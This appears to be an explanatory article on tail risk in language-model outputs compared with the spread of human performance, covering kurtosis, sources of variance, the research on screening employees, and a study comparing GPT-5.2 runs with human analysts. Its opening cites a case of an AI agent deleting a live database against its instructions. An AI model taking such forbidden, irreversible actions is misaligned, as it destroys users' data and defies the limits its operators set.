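# Rare bad outputs from language models, compared with the spread of human performance, and what testing and selection can do about them

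## What the spread and the tail of a set of results are

A language model is a program that produces text in response to written requests. Many can now also edit files, send messages and run commands on computers, and companies use them for work that people did before. A model can do this work well on average but occasionally produce something far worse than a competent person would. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several failures by agents that had looked capable in testing. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how bad its worst results are and how often they occur. An average score is a poor guide to both, so this section starts with the statistics of spread.

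### Mean, variance, quantiles and the bell curve

Suppose a person or a machine completes many tasks and someone scores each result for quality. The scores and how often each occurs form a distribution. The mean is the average score. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the same units as the scores. A quantile is the score below which a given share of results fall, so 1% of results fall below the 1% quantile. The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, which here means the bad end unless stated otherwise. An outlier is a single result far out in the tail.

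The best-known distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean and variance determine its whole shape, and results become rarer very quickly farther from the mean. A result more than three standard deviations below the mean occurs about once in 740 tries, one more than four below about once in 32,000, and one more than six below about once in a billion. If the quality of a worker's output followed a normal distribution, one could measure the mean and variance on a few hundred tasks and calculate how often disasters occur.

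Many quantities follow a bell curve, including guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar and women's heights. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) traces the pattern to the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the theorem's standard form. For large enough N, the average of N independent draws from any distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ² is approximately normal, with mean μ and variance σ²/N.

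Extreme totals are rare because nearly all the small influences must push the same way, and very few combinations do that. Of the possible sequences of 100 coin tosses, only one is all heads, while about 10²⁹ have exactly 50 heads. According to the reference page *Central Limit Theorem(s)*, the theorem requires many effectively independent contributions, none large enough to dominate the rest, and correlations between them that are not too strong. A report whose quality depends on hundreds of small choices of wording may well meet these conditions, but one whose writer misread the question does not, because that mistake outweighs everything else. The theorem explains how a bell curve can arise, but we have to measure whether a given kind of work produces one, for people or for models.

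### Heavy tails, and an average that hides them

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme results are much more common than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give. The usual single-number measure is kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis, K, is the average of the fourth power of each result's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A result one standard deviation out contributes 1 to that average and a result ten out contributes 10,000, so a few outliers can determine K. For a normal distribution, K is 3. Many software packages report K − 3, the "excess" kurtosis, so it is worth checking which version is used before comparing figures. *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* (Westfall, 2014) argues that the only unambiguous interpretation of kurtosis concerns the tails, meaning outliers already in the data or a tendency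 to produce them. It rejects the long-standing textbook description of kurtosis as the pointedness of the peak.

Here is an example with numbers. A worker's quality score is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, except that one result in 1,000 comes from a different normal distribution, also with variance 1 but centred at −20. Statisticians call such a combination a mixture. Its mean is −0.02, which nobody would notice. Its variance is

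$$1 + 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 20^2 \approx 1.4$$

so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.18, which looks like a slightly erratic worker. The kurtosis, however, goes from 3 to about 84, and some 98% of its numerator comes from the one result in a thousand. Someone who assumed a normal distribution with this mean and variance would expect a score of −20 or worse less than once in 10⁶⁰ results. The true figure is about once in 2,000. Ranking by averages does no better: a rival with a mean of −0.05 and no disasters at all would come out behind.

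The problem shows up only in quantiles far enough into the tail. The mixture's 1% quantile is −2.37, close to the ordinary worker's −2.33, but its 0.05% quantile is −20, compared with −3.29 for the ordinary worker.

Estimates of the kurtosis of a model's results are unreliable because kurtosis depends heavily on rare extreme results, which a small test can easily miss. In 100 results from this mixture, there is a 90% chance that none comes from the bad component, and the kurtosis is then near 3. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes from five known distributions. For the lognormal, which is lopsided with one long tail, the great majority of joint estimates of lopsidedness and kurtosis were very far from the true values even in samples of 1,000. They conclude that a reliable estimate takes thousands of data points, especially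 where tails are heavy. A low kurtosis from a small test is therefore weak evidence that a tail is light.

Human errors can also follow a mixture distribution. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, describe an experiment in which people estimated the areas of shapes. Some participants judged an irregular blob by eye, and their errors were roughly normal. Others calculated the area of a triangle from its base and height, given as numbers. Most of their answers were exactly right and a few were wrong, sometimes badly, so the distribution had high kurtosis. In the model that the researchers fitted to each person, the median share of answers containing any error was 92% for the blob and 5% for the arithmetic. They suggest that perception pools many independent signals, much as the central limit theorem requires,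 while arithmetic uses a rule that people either apply correctly or get wrong. Comparing "human error" with "model error" without considering the kind of task is therefore likely to mislead.

### What "less normally distributed" can mean

Many tests record only success or failure. Statisticians call such a result a Bernoulli variable. It takes only two values, so it cannot be normally distributed, whether a person or a language model produces it. If the probability of success is θ, the mean is θ and the variance is θ(1 − θ), so the mean determines the spread. For these tests, the common claim that language models' errors are less normally distributed than people's therefore cannot be right or wrong as it stands.

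The kurtosis of right-or-wrong results adds no information either, and it can be misleading. It is about 8 for a worker who fails one task in ten and about 998 for a worker who fails one in a thousand, so the better worker's results count as much less normal by this measure.

The average of many success-or-failure outcomes is approximately normal, but this describes the uncertainty of a test score rather than the shape of individual results. Even for scores, the approximation can be inaccurate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions and found that error bars meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoid the approximation for this reason and model the success-or-failure outcomes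 directly.

The claim is meaningful only if it refers to something that comes in degrees. One candidate is severity, such as the money lost or the hours of repair needed after each bad result. Another is the size of a numerical error, such as the difference between the true price of something and a person's or model's estimate. A third is the failure rate on each task. A worker might fail about 5% of the time on every task, or never on most tasks and always on a few. These measures can give different results. For example, a model's price estimates might have thinner tails than a person's, while its rare harmful actions on a database do far more damage.

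### Where the spread comes from

Results vary for at least four reasons, which a single variance combines into one number. Workers differ from each other, and so do models. Tasks differ in difficulty. Results can also change when a task is reworded without changing its meaning, which is called prompt sensitivity. Finally, the same model can give different results for identical requests, which is called run-to-run variation.

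That last source comes from the way these programs write. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software normally draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If at some point "keep" has most of the probability and "delete" has 0.001, about one in a thousand runs that reach that point will continue with "delete", and the rest of the output will build on it. A model's output distribution for a request is the set of all outputs it could give, each with its probability. Software can instead take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), which shows only one output from that distribution.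 *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term query risk for the probability that a given request produces a harmful output, and the same idea applies to any other specified kind of bad output.

Most of this has a counterpart in human judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat judgment as a kind of measurement, and the paper *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies their scheme to doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another ("level noise"). Doctors may respond differently to particular kinds of tumour ("pattern noise"), and the same doctor may draw differently when tired or hurried ("occasion noise"). The scheme also separates noise from bias, with mean squared error equal to bias squared plus noise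 squared. For a model answering one request, bias is the part of the error that repeats on every run, and variance is the part that changes.

There is one large practical difference. A person asked the same question twice remembers the first answer. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out, a model can answer again with no trace of its earlier attempt, so for models one can measure run-to-run variation directly. Wang splits the total accordingly:

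total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to the same question

Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while model B has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both score 50% and have a total variance of 0.25, but all of A's variance is between tasks and all of B's is between runs. Retrying often fixes B's failures but never A's. However, a user can learn which tasks not to give A, whereas B is equally likely to fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues propose a consistency score that averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B.

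The wording of the questions also adds to the spread. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased standard test questions and added typos and extra spaces to them. They found that these changes could account for up to half of the variance in a model's right-or-wrong results. They ran each version once, so their figure includes some run-to-run variation and is an upper limit for the effect of wording alone.

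The proportions also depend on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model explained 41% of the variance in how original the outputs were, the prompt 36%, and repeated runs 11%. For the sheer quantity of output the figures were 51%, 4% and 34%. (The prompts in that study included instructions to adopt a persona or keep to a format, so they differed by more than wording.)

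An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the results, so it is not obvious whether the worker is the model alone or the model combined with its software. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a coefficient that runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it is fully repeatable. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and software scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models regardless of software scored 0.15 to 0.84. A buyer who wants to know about failures should therefore test the combination they will use.

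### Scale, and the decision it forces

The importance of a small failure probability grows in proportion to the number of requests. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million requests a day, a failure with probability one in a million occurs on average once a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days have two or more and others none. A clerk who answers 50 requests a day, 250 days a year, would need 80 years to answer a million, so a fault this rare in one clerk would probably never be noticed. Language models now receive billions of queries a day, and at one billion the same rate gives an average of a thousand failures daily. The average stays the same even when failures cluster, as they can when many users send the same troublesome request to copies of one model.

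So whether a risk is acceptable depends on how severe it is as well as how rare. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for minor violations and 1 for the gravest. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks, though few businesses would consider the two equally bad. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging would obscure the tail.

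Older safety-critical industries set limits on specific events. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in their account, works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which specifies the kind of result, the tolerated rate and the unit of exposure. Someone deploying a language model must likewise decide which results are unacceptable and how often each may occur. If a company handles 10,000 requests a day and can tolerate ten clumsy replies a day, it needs a rate of one in 1,000. If it can tolerate wrongly deleting a customer's records once in ten years, it needs a rate of about one in 36 million. A test on several thousand requests can check the limit on clumsy replies, but it is far too small to check the limit on deletions.

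## How people's performance is distributed and how employers screen it

Employers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. A company can't watch a job applicant for 80 years to find out whether they will ever delete a customer's records, so it relies on interviews, tests, a trial period and supervision. How well these work depends on how people's performance varies, and managers and researchers have long assumed that performance follows a bell curve.

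### Whether people's performance follows a bell curve

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this assumption on 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They fitted a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, or power law, to each sample and measured how far each distribution was from the data. In a Pareto distribution, the share of people above a level x is proportional to x^−α for some constant α, so each doubling of the level cuts the share by the same factor. Very high values are far more common than in a normal distribution. The Pareto distribution fitted better in 186 of the samples. For example, among 25,006 agricultural researchers, a normal distribution predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles in the field's top journals over nine and a half years, but 460 did.

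Most of these measures count successes, but one of the five studies covered 17 kinds of error and misconduct among 57,300 athletes, such as fielding errors in baseball and yellow cards in football. The Pareto distribution fitted all 17 better than a bell curve did. A few athletes made far more errors than a bell curve would predict, though playing time could explain some of this. A baseball player who fields every day has more chances to make an error than a substitute does, and managers give the most playing time to good players. O'Boyle and Aguinis grouped baseball players by position and checked some measures within single teams and seasons, but they counted total errors rather than errors per chance.

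Other distributions can also easily fit counts like these better than a normal distribution does. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a normal distribution would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of articles.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that much of the departure from normality comes from the choice of measure. They argue that a measure shows the true distribution only if it reflects behaviour, combines several behaviours, covers a fixed period and compares similar jobs. It must also include the full range of performers and of performance, and people's motives must not distort it. For example, a count of articles by people who have published in a top journal omits everyone who tried and failed. Their main demonstration, as Marritt describes it in *The performance distribution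 in your organisation is not the one you think*, is that sampling only the upper end of a normal distribution gives highly lopsided data. When Beck and colleagues used measures that came closer to meeting their conditions, a normal distribution fitted better.

Supervisors' ratings are the usual alternative to counting output, but they have the opposite problem: they can make performance look closer to a normal distribution than it is. O’Boyle and Aguinis left them out because employers often instruct raters to follow a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards to fit one. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings fitted a normal distribution while objective measures did not. Marritt simulated a company that hired the top fifth of applicants, dismissed 5% of staff each year and lost some of its best people to competitors. After five years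 the true distribution of ability was visibly non-normal, but random error in the ratings kept them looking roughly like a bell curve.

Later work has mostly found distributions between a bell curve and a power law. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples that included bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers. A distribution with an exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples, which they attribute to workers accumulating output at steady but different rates. In a pure exponential distribution, about one person in 55 is more than three standard deviations above the mean and about one in 1,100 is more than six above. In a normal distribution, the figures are one in 740 and one in a billion. In Daniel and Todd's review, *How much does performance differ between people*, the top 1% account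 for anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total, depending on the field.

Nearly all of this research is about star performers, and it is a poor guide to disasters. Output counts can't go below zero, so a clerk who processes no forms all day gets the same score as one who deletes the whole archive. Ratings also have a lowest grade. So even if Beck and colleagues are right about ordinary job performance, that is little reason to think the severity of people's worst mistakes follows a bell curve.

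### One person's bad days, and ordinary error rates

These samples mostly have one total per person, so they show how people differ from each other but not how one person's work varies from day to day. Joo and colleagues warn that different processes may drive the two kinds of variation. An employer needs to know which is larger, because replacing people only helps with the differences between them. Ratings don't help much with this. Marritt puts the agreement between two supervisors rating the same worker at about 0.52 (where 1 is perfect), so roughly half the variance in a single rating comes from something other than the worker's general standard.

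People make mistakes fairly often even in simple tasks. Raymond Panko, who compiled dozens of studies of such tasks, gives an error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication. In the experiment by Sundh and colleagues, the rate for triangle areas was 5%. Someone who makes a mistake in 1.5% of steps, independently each time, and never checks their work has a 53% chance of making at least one mistake in a 50-step job.

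An error rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Multiplying two five-digit numbers can give a ten-digit answer. Getting the last digit of such an answer wrong changes it by at most 9, while getting the first digit wrong changes it by at least a billion. If a person is equally likely to get each digit wrong, the sizes of their errors have an extremely heavy tail.

### How much serious harm a few people cause

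Serious harm often looks highly concentrated among a few people. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analysed 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 US physicians from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the claims. This does not necessarily mean that removing those physicians would prevent nearly a third of malpractice.

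Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, explain why this kind of inference fails. If a city has 1,000 police officers and five serious complaints, each against a different officer, then 0.5% of officers account for all the complaints, even if the complaints fell on them at random. To correct for this, Chalfin and Kaplan repeatedly assign the complaints to officers at random and use the result as the baseline.

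One study covered 11,283 Chicago officers, who received 2,566 complaints about the use of force in five years. The 2% of officers with the most complaints accounted for 26.2% of them. If the complaints had been assigned to officers at random, the top 2% would still have accounted for 18.3%, because about 250 officers, more than 2% of the force, would have received two or more complaints by chance alone.

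The malpractice figures hold up better under this check. If the 66,426 claims had fallen at random on about 900,000 physicians, roughly the country's total, the unluckiest 1% would have received about 17% of them, compared with the actual 32%. Chance could therefore account for about half of the 32%, and the rest reflects real differences between physicians or their work. Some of those differences are unrelated to carelessness. According to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016), the claim-prone physicians tended to practise riskier specialities. Boodman (2016) reported another suggestion that some doctors accept riskier patients and perform riskier procedures. Studdert accepted this but said that it did not explain the whole pattern, and that substandard care was the obvious candidate for the rest.

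Even if bad outcomes really are concentrated among a few people, an employer can use this only if it can identify those people in advance. Chalfin and Kaplan tested whether this was possible for Chicago police officers hired between 2000 and 2007. They ranked the officers by complaints during their 18-month probation, then simulated replacing the worst with officers from the middle of the ranking. Over the next ten years, replacing the worst 2% would have prevented 2% of use-of-force complaints, and replacing the worst 10% would have prevented 6%.

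A simple formula shows why the effect is so small. Suppose an employer replaces a share q of its staff. Each person removed would have caused h times the average harm, and each replacement causes r times the average. Then

$$\text{reduction in harm} = q\,(h - r)$$

In the five-year data, the top 2% of officers received 26.2% of the complaints, so h is about 13. The other officers received about 0.75 times the average, which is a reasonable value for r, and the formula then gives a reduction of about 25%. But that calculation selects the worst officers after the complaints have been made, so their records include bad luck. Chalfin and Kaplan also selected officers using only their probation records, and the resulting 2% reduction implies that h − r was about 1. Past conduct still predicted future conduct. Of the officers in the worst 2% for force complaints during probation, 17.7% were in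 the worst 2% again over the following decade, nearly nine times the share expected by chance.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since many incidents go unreported and some complaints are unfounded. The simulation also omits officers who left the department before 2017, perhaps including some of the worst. I still expect the general pattern to hold elsewhere, because a short record provides little information about rare events.

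### How hiring tests work

Employers also try to screen people before they start. The validity of a hiring test is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all and 1 means they predict it perfectly. How much the test helps depends on its validity, the share of applicants hired (the selection ratio), and the share who would be satisfactory anyway. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that combine the three.

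The calculation assumes that test scores X and performance Y both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that

$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where r is now the validity and E stands for everything that the test misses. Suppose half of the applicants would be satisfactory (Y above 0), the validity is 0.40, and the employer hires the top tenth, which means scores above 1.28. An applicant with score x is satisfactory with probability Φ(rx/√(1 − r²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The average score in the top tenth is about 1.75, which gives Φ(0.77), or about 78%. (Averaging over the whole top tenth, rather than using its mean score, changes this by less than a percentage point.) So a fairly weak correlation raises the share of satisfactory hires from 50% to about 78%. An employer that has to hire half of its applicants gets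 only 63%.

In this example, the average hire performs 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, put the standard deviation of a worker's yearly output at 40% of salary or more. For a job that pays $40,000 a year, this gain is therefore worth at least $11,000 per hire per year.

A validity of 0.40 is about as good as a single method gets. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set out the estimates that they published in 2022 next to those from 1998:

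| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Standard deviation across settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

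Much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Existing staff may have a narrower range of scores than applicants, which lowers the correlation, so researchers used to adjust their estimates upwards. Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, and that employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them. The range was therefore only slightly narrower, and the standard adjustment was much too large. Newer data have lowered the figure for cognitive tests again, to 0.23.

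Validity also varies between workplaces. Structured interviews would have a validity below 0.18 in about one workplace in ten. Employers can compensate by combining methods. Average validity across all possible combinations of five common methods was 0.47.

### Why a better average may not prevent disasters

Suppose that 1% of applicants would cause a disaster if hired, and that they are the bottom 1% on the same scale of performance that the test predicts. Under the Taylor-Russell model, hiring the top tenth of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.40 reduces their share from 1 in 100 applicants to roughly 1 in 1,800 hires. On these assumptions, the test is much better at screening out disastrous hires than mediocre ones.

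I think these assumptions are usually wrong for the disasters that employers worry about most. The validities in the table are correlations with overall performance, which may have little to do with a tendency to cause one specific kind of disaster. For example, a structured interview might identify fast and accurate clerks without showing which of them will embezzle. If a test has a correlation of 0.10 with such a tendency, the share of disaster-prone hires falls only from 1% to 0.6%. If the correlation is zero, the share stays at 1%, however much the test improves average performance.

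An ordinary validation study of perhaps 200 workers is too small to show which case applies, because it will usually include nobody who causes a one-in-1,000 disaster. Some disasters also don't depend on what kind of person is doing the job. If any tired clerk might mistake the live database for the test copy, a hiring test has no trait to detect.

### Probation, dismissal, licensing and supervision

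Probation gives the employer months of real work to judge, which is good for finding frequent faults but poor for finding rare ones. Chicago officers received about 0.045 force complaints each per year in the five-year data. At that rate, an officer three times as complaint-prone as average would have an 81% chance of completing an 18-month probation without a complaint, compared with 93% for an average officer. A longer record helps. When Chalfin and Kaplan used five years of complaints to simulate replacing the worst 5% of officers, the department avoided slightly more than a tenth of force complaints over the remaining six and a half years. But those officers had already had five years to do harm, and officers are generally harder to dismiss after probation.

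Dismissing workers based on ratings has a similar problem. If about half the variance in ratings is error, only about four in ten workers rated in the bottom 5% actually perform in the bottom 5%. The rest were rated too low by chance, although many of them will still be below average.

Licensing adds a minimum standard of training and examination. It also lets a licensing board stop someone dismissed by one employer from doing the same job for another. Like a hiring test, an examination mainly measures knowledge and skill, so the power to withdraw a licence probably does more to limit misconduct than the examination does.

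Supervision is different because it can act on the work as well as the worker. If a second person reviews every irreversible action and catches 90% of the serious mistakes, serious harm falls by 90%, even if every worker is equally likely to make them. Many jobs don't allow this. For example, nobody can review a police officer's use of force before it happens. But supervision can also change how people behave because they know they might get caught. Chalfin and Kaplan leave this effect out of their simulation, and they conclude that systems for flagging problem officers should aim above all at deterrence and accountability.

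### When screening people works

Screening works when a person's tendency to cause harm is stable, when the harm is more concentrated than chance would make it, and when something the employer can observe early predicts it. Chalfin and Kaplan stress that concentration and predictability are separate. Screening will not help if a few officers cause most of the trouble each year but they are different officers every year. If harm is predictable but spread almost evenly, the employer would have to replace much of its workforce to reduce it substantially.

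Employers can use frequent, minor events to identify who is at risk of a rare, serious one. Lawsuits against police officers are too rare to predict from earlier lawsuits, but allegations by civilians are much more common. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a study by Rozema and Schanzenbach, the 1% of Chicago officers with the most allegations had almost five times as many lawsuit payouts. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city just over $6 million from 2009 to 2014. Chicago paid nearly $50 million a year for police misconduct over that period, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, so the saving would have been only about 2%.

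Errors can also cluster in a type of work rather than in a person, so an employer may not need to remove anyone. If a surgeon's bad results nearly all come from one operation, the hospital can assign that operation to someone else. The hospital still needs enough past cases of that operation to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

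## Comparing a model with people on the same task

When a surgeon is weak at one operation, giving it to a colleague works because the surgeon's errors cluster there. Language models' errors may not cluster this way. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who makes one calculus error usually makes others, and people who are out of their depth often say that they don't know. According to Schneier and Sanders, a model's mistakes are spread almost evenly across topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to generate the claim that cabbages eat goats, and its answer sounds equally confident either way. They think this weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, separates model mistakes from human ones.

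If they are right, an employer can't protect against errors by keeping the model off its weak topics, because it has none in particular, and a supervisor can't use hesitation to spot the answers that need checking. But the essay offers examples rather than measurements, and it dates from January 2025, several generations of models ago.

A company can test both parts of the claim. To test for clustering, it could ask a model 100 questions on each of ten topics. If the model got 5% wrong overall and its errors fell at random, each topic would have about five errors, give or take two, so a topic with 15 would be strong evidence of clustering. To test confidence, the company could have the model mark each answer as sure or unsure. If the model marked 100 of the 1,000 answers as unsure and the marks carried no information, about five of the 50 errors would be among those 100. If 30 were, checking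 a tenth of the answers would catch 60% of the errors. People have to take the same test, because the claim is about a difference between them and models. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention that the wording of a poll question can drastically change people's answers too.

The comparisons below measure something else, namely how widely the answers to a single question spread.

### How to set up the comparison

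To compare a language model with people, researchers give many separate runs of the model the same question and instructions that the people received, then compare the two sets of answers. The design comes from studies of human researchers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams could disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because an analysis like this involves many defensible choices about which data to drop, what to measure and which statistical model to fit, and different choices lead to different answers.

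The model's runs have to be independent. In a trial for *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents that shared a file system looked at each other's outputs, so the researchers isolated each agent for the real experiment. The numbers of people and runs should be similar, since the worst of 1,000 results will usually be worse than the worst of 100 even when both come from the same distribution. Researchers need to report quantiles as well as means.

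### 164 human teams and 158 runs of one model

In an earlier project, 164 teams of researchers estimated six yearly trends from 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave that project's materials to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and collected 158 runs. The trading data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them. The model wrote code, the study's software ran it on the real data, and the model revised the code if it failed.

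The human results had been public for years, so the model might have learned them in training. To check, the researchers gave it the first halves of several passages from the published paper, and it could not reproduce the rest. They argue that any remaining leakage would make the model's choices look more human, which would shrink the differences they found.

The table shows the estimates for all six questions, in percent change per year. The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the estimates, and the interdecile range (IDR) is the width of the middle 80%. The realized spread is roughly the gross profit of the trader who takes the other side of an order.

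| Yearly trend in | IQR, model | IQR, people | IDR, model | IDR, people | Lowest and highest, model | Lowest and highest, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 | −6.6 and 213 | −171 and 74,491 |
| Realized spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 | −187 and 1,390 | −186,075 and 4,124 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | −5.8 and −1.8 | −118 and 8.7 |
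| Clients' realized spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 | −96 and 70 | −6,275,383 and 870 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 | −8.6 and 981 | −453 and 69.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 | −42 and 33 | −8,255 and 1,119 |

Huang and colleagues describe the model's estimates as generally less dispersed than the human estimates, but the difference is much clearer toward the extremes than in the middle of the distribution. The model's IQR was smaller on three of the six questions, equal on one and larger on two. Its IDR was smaller on five. The lowest human estimate was below the model's lowest on all six questions, and the highest human estimate was above the model's highest on five.

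The ratio of the IDR to the IQR also gives a rough check on a distribution's shape, separately from its width. In a normal distribution it is 1.9. For the human estimates it was about 3 or more on every question, and almost 12 for trading revenue. For the model it was 1.8 for market efficiency, between 2.5 and 3.1 on three other questions, and 29 for market orders. On clients' share of volume, the model's estimates were so close together that the ratio means little. On the other five questions, the common claim that model errors are less normal than human errors is right by this measure only for market orders.

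Means and standard deviations would have been useless here because a single outlier can dominate them. One human team estimated that clients' realized spread changed by −6,275,383% a year. The human median was 0.1%, but that one estimate accounts for nearly all of the human mean of −38,276% and more than 99% of the human variance on the question. The model also produced outliers. On market efficiency, 80% of its runs gave answers between −4.1% and 3.4%, but one gave 213%, which accounts for about 97% of the variance. Kurtosis doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it can never be much larger than the number of results in the sample, and one dominant outlier raises it most of the way to that limit. It was about 160 for the people and 150 for the model.

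### Why the human tails were longer

The longest tails in the human results came largely from the choice of method. To estimate a yearly trend, a researcher can fit a straight line through the data or average the relative changes from one period to the next. For market efficiency, 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes and 32% used daily data. Huang and colleagues attribute the long lower tail to the combination, because averaging daily relative changes introduces a bias that compounds over a year.

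Such a bias can be large. Suppose a quantity alternates between 10 and 11 from day to day, with no trend. It rises by 10% one day and falls by 9.1% the next, so the average daily change is about +0.45%, which compounds to +211% over a year of 250 trading days. A straight line fitted to the same data would be almost flat. The bias here is upward, whereas for market efficiency it was downward. Relative changes can also become very large in either direction if the quantity approaches zero or turns negative, as a trading profit can.

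In all 158 runs, the model fitted a straight line to both market efficiency and clients' share of volume, which avoided the problem. In a post on *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld writes, "You can tell it's AI. No left tail." He calls this a benevolent AI error because the model departed from human practice and so undid a bias.

On the same two questions, none of the model's runs trimmed or capped outliers in the data, while about a third of the human teams did. Consistently leaving outliers alone happened to suit these data, so the results don't show that the model was more careful. On a dataset full of corrupted entries, the same approach could easily give the model the longer tail.

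### The question on which the model had the longer tail

A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best available price. The question about clients' use of market orders needed less judgment than most, because the data labelled which trades were market orders. Half of the human estimates were between −0.6% and 0.2% a year. The model's median was close, at 0.5%, but a tenth of its runs gave 120% or more, and one gave 981%. These answers are almost certainly wrong, because a share of trades that more than doubled every year would soon pass 100%.

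Huang and colleagues don't explain this tail, but one of their analyses narrows down the cause. They classified the choices that every team and every run made at the main decision points, such as what to measure and how often to sample it, then recalculated all the estimates from those choices alone. The model's highest estimate for market orders fell from 981% to −0.1%, and its 213% outlier on market efficiency disappeared. So the model's choice of methods did not produce these outliers. Particular runs probably made mistakes in carrying out the methods or reporting the results, such as a coding error or a mix-up of units.

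The IDR of the human estimates instead grew on all six questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that some teams had tuned their treatment of outliers to remove extreme results. If so, the recalculation undid corrections that those teams had made after noticing absurd answers.

For someone choosing between the two, the tails differ in how likely an error is to recur. A coding slip affects one run and often won't recur in the next. A biased method gives a similar wrong answer each time the same person uses it, but a colleague with different habits may avoid it.

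### Few methods, and sometimes a different answer

On market efficiency, the decision points allow 1,440 combinations of choices, and the model's runs used very few of them. Every run fitted a line, and 75% used annual data, compared with 45% of the human teams. When choosing which time intervals to compare, 67% of runs picked an option that only 10% of people picked. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Something similar seems to happen when language models stand in for people in surveys and economic games. According to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), they often match the most common human response but vary much less than people do.

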